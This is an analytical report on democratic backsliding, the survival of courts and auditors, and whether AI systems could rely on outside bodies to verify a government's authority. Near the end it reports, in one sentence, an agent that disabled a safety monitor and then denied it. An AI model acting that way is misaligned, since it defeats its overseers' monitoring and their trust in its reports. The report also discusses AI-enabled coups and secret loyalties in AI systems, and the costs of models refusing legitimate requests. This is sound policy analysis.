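V-Dem's experts recorded a steep decline in US executive oversight and a smaller one in the courts. Nord and colleagues report that the oversight rating fell from 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and that the 2025 fall was the largest of any country's. In the survey's wording, an adverse finding against officials went from likely to somewhere between unlikely and an even chance. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall to Congress, although V-Dem confirms in a release statement that the rating covers bodies other than Congress.

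The index of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 between 2024 and 2025. That index runs from 0 to 1 and combines five indicators, so its decline is not directly comparable with a 1.8-point drop on a single rating. High court independence and compliance with the courts also fell substantially. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the experts saw much more damage to auditors and investigators than to judges. Their 2025 ratings predate *Slaughter*.

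The Century Foundation, an American think tank, reached a similar view of the presidency. Its *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) lowered the executive's score from 9 out of 10 to 3. Both projects rely on judgment, and people who dislike the administration may grade it harshly, but the dismissals are a matter of public record.

The executive oversight rating seems low, given that one active body can be enough for a high score and GAO issued several adverse findings in 2025. The experts may have given more weight to the inspectors general and the Justice Department, or lowered the rating because GAO's findings had so little effect.

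#### Courts that outlasted auditors, or courts that let them go

One reading of the American record is that courts outlast auditors. Trump dismissed the inspectors general by email in his first week, while federal judges were still blocking his policies more than a year later. Judges are harder to remove because they have life tenure, and a president can replace them only as seats open.

On the other reading, the courts survived but allowed the president to remove other checks. The Supreme Court let him keep fired officials out of office while they sued, then abolished the protection that would have restored them. This did not require capturing the Court, which had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since at least 2010, years before Trump ran for president. Justices he appointed also voted against him in the tariff case and in *Cook*. A sincere reading of the Constitution explains *Slaughter*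 at least as well as loyalty to him does.

The two readings are compatible, but they have different implications for someone who relies on both courts and regulators. An honest court can still rule against the government on tariffs or troops after making regulators easier to dismiss. But *Slaughter* opened dozens of commissions to presidential capture in one day, whereas a president who had to wait for terms to end might need years to capture them one at a time.

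## Whether one independent body still constrains a government after others are captured

American judges ruled that Trump had dismissed the inspectors general illegally, but the inspectors did not get their jobs back. Even an independent body often needs others to act on its work. How far it can constrain a government after other bodies are captured depends on which of them it relies on and whether it can work without them.

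### The path of one audit finding

Suppose a ministry pays a contractor $40 million for a road that the contractor never builds. Auditors compare the invoices with the empty site and publish a report. A prosecutor uses the report to charge the contractor and the official who approved the payment. A court convicts both and orders them to repay the money, and treasury staff collect it, seizing property if necessary. The public gets its money back only if all four do their jobs.

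| Who fails to act | What can still happen | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | A whistleblower or journalist may discover the fraud | Usually the whole case, because nobody has traced the payment |
| Prosecutor | Voters can read the report | The trial, perhaps permanently if the legal deadline for charges passes |
| Court | The evidence comes out at the trial | The money and the punishment, and an acquittal may rule out a second trial |
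| Officials who enforce judgments | The judgment remains valid | The money, until a later government collects it |

If each group has a 90 percent chance of doing its part, whatever the others do, the public recovers its money about 66 percent of the time. If the government captures the prosecutor and that group's chance drops to 10 percent, the public recovers its money only 7 percent of the time. Making the auditors infallible would raise this to just 8 percent. It would help much more if auditors could take the case to court themselves when the prosecutor refused. If they managed to do so half the time, the public would recover its money about 40 percent of the time. Some audit offices have powers of this kind. Brazil's can order officials to repay money, although government lawyers have to enforce the order in court.

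A government that wants to protect the contractor needs only one of the four to fail. In *The would-be autocrats' toolkit*, van Lit and van Ham (2025) collected more than 400 actions that elected governments took to undermine democracy and sorted them into seven types. One type is evasion, which Freeman had earlier defined as "breaking the chain of accountability". The unpublished Polish judgments and the Turkish courts' refusal to free Can Atalay both broke the chain at its last step, after honest judges had ruled.

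Courts are better placed than auditors to constrain a government because they act late in the process of holding it to account, and because citizens, companies and opposition parties can usually bring cases to them directly. A court can therefore do a good deal without an honest auditor or prosecutor, but it still needs officials to obey it.

### Courts and the survival of democracy

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) tested separately whether democracies with stronger courts are more likely to avoid an autocratization episode and whether, once in an episode, they are more likely to avoid becoming autocracies. Of the 84 episodes that began in democracies and ended between 1900 and 2019, democracy survived only 19 (23 percent).

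They used two V-Dem indices that run from 0 to 1. The judicial index combines the independence of the courts with the government's respect for their rulings and the constitution. The legislative index combines parliament's powers with the rating for executive oversight, which covers auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen. The estimates below adjust for national income, past experience of democracy, coups and several other factors. A positive number means stronger constraints are associated with a better chance of success. Standard errors are in parentheses.

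| Constraint on the government | Avoiding an episode | Surviving an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial | 1.52 (0.54) | 1.89 (0.70) |
| Legislative, including auditors and prosecutors | 0.08 (0.38) | −0.05 (0.48) |

Both judicial estimates from the probit model are statistically significant, but neither legislative estimate is. In an average year of an episode, about 14 percent of the democracies broke down. For a country at that average risk, a judicial score 0.3 points higher would cut the risk to about 5 percent, and a score 0.3 points lower would raise it to about 31 percent.

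Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims. Their judicial index rises when the government obeys judges, and a leader who obeys judges may be less determined to end democracy. Using the previous year's scores only reduces this problem. The result is therefore evidence about courts that governments obey, not about independent courts that they ignore. The legislative result is weak evidence about auditors because that index mostly measures parliament's own powers.

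*Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) compares 22 more recent cases using V-Dem's rating of high court independence, which runs from 0 to 4. In the ten countries that remained democracies, the average fell from 2.6 to 1.8. In the 12 that became autocracies, it started lower, at 2.1, and fell further, to about 0.8.

### When several pressures combined

Laebens and Lührmann (2021), in *What halts democratic erosion?*, examined three democracies that survived an episode of erosion, namely Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). They found that the erosion stopped when the president faced several pressures at once. Term limits or independent judges restricted the president, while civil society, parliament or rival politicians pushed back. Economic trouble and anger over corruption helped bring these pressures together.

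In South Korea, journalists reported in 2016 that a friend of President Park Geun-hye had improper influence over the government, and huge protests followed. Parliament impeached Park that December with votes from her own party, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. Yet Kaufman notes that V-Dem's rating of the high court had fallen to 0.76, meaning it almost always sided with the government. The judges may have been more independent than V-Dem's experts thought, or they may have felt free to rule against Park only after she had lost parliament and the public. If they were waiting for her to weaken, their ruling completed a fall that others had begun.

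Parliament and the Constitutional Court acted together again after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Parliament impeached him within two weeks, and the court unanimously removed him the following April. Kim, in *South Korea's Democracy Both Resilient and Fragile*, credits the two bodies with checking Yoon, but notes that no other advanced democracy has removed two presidents by impeachment in the past 25 years. The German research institute GIGA warns that polarization and partisan networks in the security services could still do further damage.

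Democracy survived in Ecuador without a strong court. The country's high court rating fell from 1.96 to 0.59 under President Rafael Correa, whose party held as many as 73 percent of the seats in parliament. Protests persuaded Correa not to run again in 2017, and his chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, then turned against him. Benin's recovery ended when a new decline began in 2018, and the country became an autocracy.

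Laebens and Lührmann chose countries where democracy survived, so their cases cannot show how often the same pressures fail to save it. Williamson and colleagues addressed this by pairing South Korea with Hungary and Ecuador with Turkey, among others. In all five democracies that survived, the leader made serious mistakes, such as mismanaging the economy or becoming entangled in corruption, and then underestimated the checks that remained. Orbán and Erdoğan mostly avoided such crises or shifted the blame. If this pattern holds more widely, a surviving court may be able to stop a leader only if the leader has also made serious mistakes.

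### Brazil from 2019 to 2025

Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019 and that year chose a prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, who was not on the shortlist that prosecutors elect. Critics soon accused Aras of shielding him. In October 2021 a Senate inquiry into the government's handling of the pandemic recommended charging Bolsonaro with nine crimes. Only the prosecutor general could charge a sitting president with ordinary crimes. In July 2022, Aras's office asked the Supreme Court to close several of the resulting cases.

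The courts were harder to influence. The Supreme Court has 11 justices, who can serve until they are 75, and Bolsonaro had only two seats to fill. Three of its justices also sit on the seven-member electoral court, which runs elections and settles disputes about them. Congress gave Bolsonaro little help. His party had won about 10 percent of the seats in the lower house, the smallest share of any ruling party in Kaufman's 22 cases. When he asked the Senate in August 2021 to impeach Justice Alexandre de Moraes, its president rejected the request within days. V-Dem's rating of the high court fell only from 3.30 to 2.98 during his presidency.

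| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | The Supreme Court rules that states and cities may set their own pandemic restrictions |
| October 30, 2022 | The electoral court announces Bolsonaro's narrow defeat by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on election night |
| November 23, 2022 | Moraes, then head of the electoral court, rejects a request to void the votes from more than half of the voting machines |
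| January 8, 2023 | Bolsonaro's supporters storm Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace |
| June 30, 2023 | The electoral court bars Bolsonaro from office until 2030, by five votes to two |
| September 11, 2025 | A Supreme Court panel convicts Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, by four votes to one |

The ban punished Bolsonaro for telling foreign ambassadors, without evidence, that Brazil's voting system was unreliable. His coup conviction carried a sentence of 27 years and three months.

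Two courts thus constrained a president while the prosecutor general's office did little, but they did not do it alone. The former commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to join Bolsonaro's plan to stay in power. The ban and the conviction came only after he had left office, and Brazil again had a prosecutor general who was willing to act when Paulo Gonet, whom Lula had appointed, brought the coup charges.

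#### Objections to the courts' methods

In March 2019 the Supreme Court's president opened an inquiry into threats and false stories about the justices without a request from prosecutors, and assigned it to Moraes without the usual random draw. The inquiry had no clear end date, and Moraes used it to order raids and block social media accounts. Critics object that this made the court victim, investigator and judge in the same matter. Supporters answer that somebody had to investigate when prosecutors would not. That defense is stronger for later years than for 2019, when the prosecutor general was Aras's predecessor, Raquel Dodge, who tried to close the inquiry as improper. The full court upheld the inquiry ten to one in June 2020.

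The coup trial raised similar complaints. Moraes led the case even though prosecutors alleged that the plotters had planned to kill him. The court's defenders reply that defendants could otherwise get rid of a judge by threatening him. Two other members of the five-judge panel were Lula's former lawyer and his former justice minister. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, argued that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction because Bolsonaro was no longer president, and voted to acquit him.

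These objections are much stronger against the open-ended inquiry than against the electoral court's work on election night, when it counted the votes and announced a result that international observers considered sound. Kaufman discusses the ban and the trial as possible examples of "constitutional hardball", tactics that stay within the law but stretch the norms of political competition. He thinks removing Bolsonaro arguably calmed Brazilian politics, but that the value of such tactics remains uncertain. US prosecutors moved more cautiously against Trump, and neither federal case reached trial before he won the 2024 election.

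Moraes's influence was still an issue in late 2026. That May, Congress had enacted a law that could shorten Bolsonaro's sentence. In November the leaders of both chambers asked Moraes to release the legal challenges to it for a vote (Mann, *Brazil Lawmakers Ask Court on Bolsonaro Law*, 2026). The court's president said that a ruling that year depended on Moraes doing so (Silva, *Brazil Court Eyes Bolsonaro Law This Year*, 2026). On December 6 a majority of the justices voted to uphold the law (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026). Lula's party called the decision a setback (la diaria, *El Supremo Tribunal Federal brasileño validó una ley*, 2026). The vote is some evidence that the court was not simply working for Lula, who had defeated Bolsonaro.

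### The evidence against relying on any one institution

Courts in Brazil and South Korea acted after a leader had become a threat. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (Van Lit, 2026) examines whether any single institution keeps elected governments from starting to dismantle democracy. The study covers 50 episodes since 1990 and tests 21 factors one at a time, including courts, parliaments, executive oversight and polarization.

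The ideal test would compare two countries identical except for one institution and see which declined. Van Lit approximated this by matching each episode of decline with a country that had not declined. One example is Hungary's episode, which V-Dem dates from 2006, with parliament's ability to investigate the government as the factor being tested.

1. A computer program discards every country outside Eastern Europe, and Hungary itself.
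2. It compares the remaining countries with Hungary in 2005 on three related ratings: executive oversight, parliament's questioning of officials and the powers of opposition parties. Countries that differ too much drop out.
3. It adds the preceding year for each country that is left, and discards any that was not a democracy in both years.
4. It picks the country whose three ratings are closest to Hungary's across the two years.

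The program picked Albania in 2013 and 2014. The two countries could differ in the strength of their parliamentary investigations. If investigations had usually been stronger in the countries that did not decline, that would suggest that strong investigations protect democracy.

No formal institution showed a statistically significant effect, but lower ideological polarization did in all six versions of the analysis. V-Dem's experts rate this kind of polarization by how far political disagreements lead to "major clashes of views". The smallest of the six estimates implies that a country 0.1 points less polarized, on a scale from 0 to 1, has about 80 percent lower odds of starting to decline. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 20 to 96 percent lower.

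The polarization result is promising but may be due to chance. With 21 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would be significant on average even if none of the factors mattered. All six versions use the same matched pairs, so their agreement does little to rule this out.

The results for institutions are even weaker evidence that institutions do not matter. The tests used small samples, in some cases fewer than 30 pairs, and van Lit warns that failing to find an effect does not show there is none. Executive oversight had the poorest matches, with only 13 of 41 pairs close enough to count as good, so we can learn very little about auditors from the study. Its results are also compatible with Boese and colleagues' finding that stronger courts are associated with fewer new episodes. They described that difference as relatively small and had almost 4,000 country-years of data in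 which to detect it.

Even a firm finding about how declines begin would not settle what happens later, because courts that do not prevent a decline from starting may still stop it. The Hungarian comparison uses institutions as they were in 2004 and 2005, five years before Orbán returned to power, and Brazil's episode begins in 2016, three years before Bolsonaro took office. The test does not cover what the courts did once these leaders were in power.

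Polarization may also affect how much a surviving court can constrain the government. A leader whose supporters regard the judges as enemies loses few votes by defying the court, so officials may feel safer ignoring a ruling. In a less divided country, a leader who ignored the same ruling might lose the next election.

### Binding, informing and keeping a record

A surviving body can bind the government, inform the public or leave a record for a later government to use. The evidence is strongest for binding the government, but only by courts whose rulings officials obey. The estimates by Boese and colleagues suggest this, as do the electoral court's handling of Brazil's 2022 election and the removal of two South Korean presidents. No comparable evidence shows an audit office or ombudsman stopping a government alone.

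The evidence that informing the public can constrain a government comes mainly from cases involving journalists. In all five surviving democracies that Williamson and colleagues studied, media reports of corruption or mismanagement helped set off protests, and in South Korea the protests pushed parliament to investigate. An honest auditor, or an ombudsman such as Poland's Adam Bodnar, could start the same process. But their findings have to reach the public, and the leaders in these cases usually put pressure on the media as well.

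The evidence that keeping a record helps comes from scattered examples. Kaufman's figures on recovery give slight, indirect support. By 2024 Brazil's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index had returned to its pre-decline level of 0.71, while Poland's had recovered only to 0.62, below its earlier 0.82. Brazil's courts had stayed independent and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had not, which probably made repair easier in Brazil, though Bolsonaro also governed for only half as long as Law and Justice. The Brazilian Senate's pandemic inquiry is a more direct example. Aras's office had done little with the inquiry's report, but in September 2025, almost four years after the senators finished their work, a Supreme Court justice ordered the police to open an investigation based on it.

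## Which outside bodies an AI system could ask about political authority

A court or audit office that survives a government's first attacks might also serve as an external verifier. This is a body outside an AI system and its developer that confirms who is making a request and whether they have the authority to make it. Its usefulness would depend on what the AI system cannot find out alone and on who controls the verifier.

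### A ministry's request to rank judges

Suppose an interior ministry gives an AI system the files of 900 judges and asks it to rank them for dismissal. The official making the request says a new law allows it. The system cannot tell from the conversation whether the law exists, whether it is valid or whether a court has suspended it.

| What the system needs to know | Where an answer might come from | How the answer could mislead |
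|---|---|---|
| Does the request come from the ministry? | An electronic signature | A real official may be acting without permission |
| Does the law exist? | The official journal | The law may not be in force yet |
| Does it cover this ranking? | The text and any rulings on it | No court may have tested the ministry's reading |
| Is it constitutional? | The constitutional court | The government may control the court |
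| Has a court suspended it? | Court records or the official journal | The government may not have published the ruling |

An AI system with web access could probably find a law's text in seconds, but finding out whether the law is still valid can be much harder. In April 2016, a system that relied on Poland's official journal would have treated the law on the Constitutional Tribunal's procedures as valid, because the government had not published the judgment against it. In November 2026, a system asking the Tribunal itself would have had to choose between two groups of judges who each claimed to lead it.

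Even a clear answer about the law would not settle whether a request is legitimate. In Hungary, Fidesz changed the law to force judges out, and Tisza later did the same, saying it aimed to repair the damage. A request to list the affected judges could have looked almost the same in both cases.

### What the developers' documents leave to the model

Anthropic publishes a constitution, revised in early 2026, that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. A passage quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* tells Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, and compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

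That instruction leaves Claude to judge whether dismissing the judges would concentrate power and whether doing so would be illegitimate. The comparison with a soldier is also weak because a soldier can see that the protesters are peaceful, while Claude may have only the judges' files and the ministry's account of the law.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on October 29, 2026. The new version has five core values, and faithfulness to human intent is their foundation (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new text with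 the previous one and found the "red lines" unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

In the previous version of its Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it would never allow uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, and also ruled out "eroding participation in civic processes". It ranked instructions by whether they came from the Spec's fixed rules, OpenAI's other messages, the developer or the user. Public authorities had no rank of their own, so a ministry counted as a user when it used a chatbot and as a developer when it built its own application, whatever its legal powers.

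The model therefore has to decide whether ranking the judges amounts to persecution. It may also have to decide whether the ranking is legal, because Mowshowitz reports that the fixed rules now put more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". To apply that rule to the ministry, the model must determine which laws apply and whether they are still in force.

OpenAI is also wary of models that rely too much on their own judgment. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants or what society should choose. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and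 beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The ministry's request could easily be one of those situations.

Under the 2025 Spec, text that reaches a model through a tool, such as a web search or an outside service, has no authority by default to give the model instructions. A verifier's reply, such as one from a court, could inform the model's decision, but it would bind the model only if OpenAI, the developer or the user had told the model to follow it. The ministry could choose which verifier the model consulted if it had built the application.

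#### Criticism of the developers' own authority

Several critics want outside checks on AI developers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic gives its model directions but gives users no way to object if the model fails them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects to Anthropic's control over the constitution, saying the company "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". A commentary in Lawfare adds that Anthropic overstates the constitution's legitimacy and understates where the power to shape AI behavior lies.

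These criticisms support outside scrutiny of Anthropic, which is a different job from confirming a ministry's authority. A board that hears users' complaints about Claude might know nothing about the law on judges. But the criticisms do weaken the case for letting a developer decide which governments are acting legitimately, since a company that answers to nobody outside is poorly placed to judge that.

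### Proposals that rely on law and public bodies

#### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse illegal orders. Human officials who break the law risk prison, lawsuits and disgrace, but an AI agent has no such fears. A would-be dictator also needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing them with "AI henchmen", the article's term for agents loyal to their superiors without regard for the law, would remove that obstacle.

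O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of limits on an AI system than moral principles. Laws also come from a small set of recognized sources and are usually more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

The AI agent could decide whether an action is legal by predicting how a court would rule. In the ministry's case, it would read the new law, the constitution and earlier judgments, then estimate whether a dismissed judge would win a lawsuit. If the judge would probably win, the agent would refuse to produce the ranking.

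O'Keefe and colleagues point out several problems with this method. Many legal rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. The agent must also ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. They compare the agent to US federal judges, who sometimes have to estimate how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law, and who clearly should not base that estimate on a particular state judge being easy to bribe.

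A packed court is a harder case than a bribed one because its judges may sincerely agree with the government that chose them. An accurate prediction of their ruling would then give the agent the government's answer. The agent could instead predict how an impartial court would rule, but it would then have to decide what impartiality requires, which is the kind of judgment it was supposed to avoid by relying on courts.

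Governments can also claim the power to interpret the law. The US president, usually acting through the Justice Department, can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether requiring AI agents to reject such an interpretation would intrude on the president's authority. In the example, the interior ministry could issue an official opinion that the ranking is lawful, and the agent would need a rule for when to disregard it.

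If AI systems followed court rulings, governments would also have a stronger reason to capture courts, because pressuring one judge could change how every AI agent interprets a law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over interpretation first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A government would then gain less from having one friendly judge, but the panel would help little if that government had appointed most of the judges in the pool.

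Participants at the 2025 workshop noted that developers would also have to choose a method of legal interpretation. Suppose the new law lets the minister "reorganize the courts". A literal reading might cover a list of judges to dismiss, while a reading based on the law's purpose might cover only moving courtrooms and merging districts. Whoever chooses the method could therefore decide the result before the ministry makes any request.

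#### The proposals on AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that leaders could seize power without human supporters by replacing human staff with AI systems loyal only to them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

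An audit for secret loyalties could show whether someone had trained the system to favor the minister, but not whether the minister's law is valid. Using several suppliers would prevent the ministry from getting every critical task done through one compliant company. Closer government oversight could stop a developer from building a system loyal to its chief executive, but it would also give the government more influence over the company that has to decide whether to help the ministry.

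#### Services that check part of the claim

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ideas for the future: "agent IDs" attesting that an AI agent has met a minimum standard for following the law, and chips that would run only agents that a public or private body had certified. Both are ways to vouch for the AI agent, but the ministry's request calls for someone to vouch for the official.

A valid electronic signature can show that an interior minister signed a request, but not that the law gives the minister the power to make it. It is uncertain whether anyone already runs a service that checks this legal authority for AI systems.

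### Who controls the possible verifiers

The most obvious bodies for an AI system to ask are courts, audit offices, data protection authorities, government AI institutes and private auditors. The table shows common arrangements, which vary by country. The row on data protection authorities is based on EU law.

| Candidate | Who appoints its leaders | Who funds it | What lets it operate | Who can dismiss its leaders |
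|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional court | Parliament, the president or both | Parliament, through the state budget | The constitution and laws on the court | Usually other judges or parliament, on narrow grounds |
| Audit office | Parliament, or the president with its consent | Parliament, often after review by the finance ministry | The constitution or a law | Usually parliament, on limited grounds |
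| Data protection authority | Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body | The state budget | EU and national law | The body named in national law, only for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post |
| Government AI institute | A minister or senior official | A ministry | Often just a government decision | A minister or senior official |
| Private auditor | Its owners | Its clients | A state license for financial audits, often none for AI audits | Its owners, while clients can end the contract |

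The government AI institute is the least independent of the five. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the government's science and technology department. Such an institute may have excellent technical staff, but the minister responsible for it sits in the same cabinet as the interior minister.

Private auditors' independence from the state depends on who hires them. An auditor working for the ministry has a commercial reason to approve the request. One working for the AI developer may not want its client to lose a large government contract. The government can put pressure on either auditor through licenses or public contracts.

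Courts, audit offices and data protection authorities have stronger legal protection than a government AI institute, yet by 2013 the leaders of all three in Hungary owed their posts to Fidesz, which held a two-thirds majority in parliament. If a government AI institute had existed then, it would have answered to the same government. An AI system could have collected approvals from all four bodies without consulting one whose leaders were chosen independently of the ruling party.

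The same five types of body would depend less on one government in some other countries. The US president cannot dismiss federal judges or the head of the Government Accountability Office, but he can now dismiss the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces many US privacy rules. An AI institute inside a federal department would also answer to him. Budget cuts or a lack of access to records can weaken a body even if its leaders stay in place.

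#### What each candidate could confirm

Even an independent body may be unable to answer the question. Many courts, including US federal courts, decide only actual disputes and do not give advice on request. An AI system could therefore mainly consult their existing rulings, which would help only if someone had already challenged the law on judges.

An audit office could say whether the ministry had the money and legal authority to buy the AI service, but auditors usually report months after the spending. A data protection authority could advise on whether the ministry may use the judges' personal files this way, but it would not normally decide whether dismissing the judges was constitutional. EU law requires organizations to consult the authority before some high-risk uses of personal data, and the authority has up to eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases.

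Government AI institutes and private auditors mostly know about AI systems. They could test whether the model ranks judges accurately or favors one political party, but they have no authority to say whether a law is valid.

### The case for outside verifiers

Courts and other public bodies have an authority that AI developers lack. Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI to decide whether an interior minister may dismiss judges, and people use their models in countries with very different constitutions. If a court rules on the minister's powers, the losing side can appeal, and parliament can change the law. A judge dismissed because of a model's legal error might never learn that a model was involved.

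An outside body may also have evidence that the model lacks. A court clerk could know that a judge suspended the law an hour ago, before any website reported it. An official at the verifier could call the ministry, ask for the original order and see that the minister never signed it.

There is also reason not to rely entirely on the models. OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the October update that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. An outside verifier would at least keep a record of the ministry's request that neither the model nor the ministry could quietly delete.

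### The case for leaving the judgment with the model or its developer

In the worst cases, the model may not need outside help. If a ministry wants judges ranked by how often they ruled against the government, the purpose is clear from the criterion, and a valid law would not make the ranking harmless. If the ministry wants a list of judges over 65 because parliament has changed the retirement age, the model has much less evidence of the purpose. An outside verifier would be most useful in that case, but the hard question is often why parliament changed the age, which a court clerk cannot answer.

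A captured verifier could also make matters worse. A model that had doubts about the ranking might go ahead once the constitutional court approved it, and the ministry could then cite both the court and the AI system in its defense. To consult the verifier, the model might have to send it confidential files on 900 judges, which a hostile government could use.

As a middle course, an AI system could ask its developer. The developer's staff can hire local lawyers, read the news and compare requests across conversations. If a ministry made a request about judges, for example, they might notice that it had asked for rankings of prosecutors and journalists the week before. The model handling the request would not have access to those earlier conversations. But the developer wants to keep its customers, and it may need licenses or contracts from the government it is judging.

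Refusing can do harm too. If the model wrongly refuses to rank the judges, ministry staff can still do the work by hand, so the mistake mostly causes delay. If it wrongly helps, hundreds of judges may lose their posts, and a later ruling in their favor may not restore them, as Ghana's auditor general found. This favors caution in a single doubtful case, but it is a weaker argument for refusing every such request, because a few AI companies could then obstruct an elected government trying to replace the judges its predecessor had installed.

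## What the pattern of capture implies for relying on several verifiers

An AI system that has reason to doubt a constitutional court could also ask an audit office and a data protection authority. The value of the extra answers depends on how likely the government is to control all three.

### The arithmetic of joint capture

Suppose an AI system consults three verifiers, and the government has an illustrative 10 percent chance of controlling each one. A captured verifier always gives the answer the government wants, and an independent one is always right.

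If the government has a 10 percent chance of capturing each of three verifiers, and the captures are independent, the chance that it controls all three is 0.1 percent. The chance that it controls at least two is 2.8 percent.

Now suppose that a single event with a 5 percent probability, such as one party winning and using a two-thirds majority, would give the government control of all three verifiers at once. To keep each verifier's total risk at 10 percent, its risk *q* without that event must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 5.3 percent. The chance that the government controls all three is then 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, or about 5.0 percent, which is fifty times the figure for independent captures. The chance that it controls at least two is about 5.8 percent.

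Each verifier is as trustworthy as before, so someone who examined them one at a time would notice no difference. Adding more verifiers barely helps. The chance of joint capture is 5.3 percent with two verifiers and 5.0 percent with either three or ten. Even if the shared event had a probability of only 1 percent, the chance of all three being captured would be about 1.1 percent, more than ten times the figure for independent captures.

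With the shared cause, learning that the government controls the audit office also raises the court's risk from 10 to 53 percent.

### Common-cause failure in engineering and AI safety

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. A power plant may have three backup pumps, but if all three are in the same basement, one flood can stop them all. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching chapter, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warns that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, and traces the first guideline on modeling them to a 1975 American reactor safety study. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as important contributors to risk in assessments of commercial nuclear plants.

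To find which components might fail together, engineers look for what they share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a location. Oversight bodies can share an appointing majority, a source of money, or a legislature that can rewrite their powers.

The simplest engineering model, the beta-factor model, divides each component's risk of failure into a shared part and a separate part. Beta is the shared fraction, one half in the example. When the separate risks are small, the chance that several components all fail is roughly beta times the risk of one failing (0.5 × 10 percent, or 5 percent), almost regardless of how many components there are.

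Some AI researchers have applied the same reasoning to safeguards on AI systems. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques would add no protection. They then compared seven real alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

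Their analysis concerns methods of designing and training AI, not courts or auditors, so it supports the arithmetic but no claim about politics. But one recommendation also applies here, since they argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often. In the example, suppose the AI system replaces the third verifier with a foreign body that is wrong 20 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the government. The chance that all three are wrong about a government request drops from 5.0 to about 1.1 percent, even though the new verifier is wrong twice as often as the old one.

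A developer who asks several AI models whether a court is still independent may not avoid the problem, because their answers could be correlated too. In a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, discussed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five coding agents running 23 models between them wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions often failed together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Models that learned about a country from much the same news coverage could easily share a mistaken view of its judges.

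### The cost of requiring unanimity

If the same cause can capture several verifiers, requiring all three to approve gives little more protection than requiring two. It also lets any captured verifier block a legitimate request.

Suppose an opposition party wants an AI system to check the voter roll for names that officials have wrongly deleted. The system asks the election commission, the data protection authority and a court whether the party may use the roll this way, and it helps only if all three approve. If the government controls only the data protection authority, that authority refuses and the party gets no help.

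| Approvals required | Harmful government request goes ahead, independent captures | The same, shared cause | Legitimate opposition request fails, independent captures | The same, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

If verifiers are captured independently, requiring three approvals instead of two cuts the risk of helping the government do harm from 2.8 to 0.1 percent. If the captures share a cause, the same change cuts that risk only from 5.8 to 5.0 percent and more than triples the risk of wrongly turning away the opposition. Adding the less reliable foreign body would make wrongful refusals more common still. If it wrongly refused one request in five and every verifier had to approve, the opposition would be turned away about 32 percent of the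 time.

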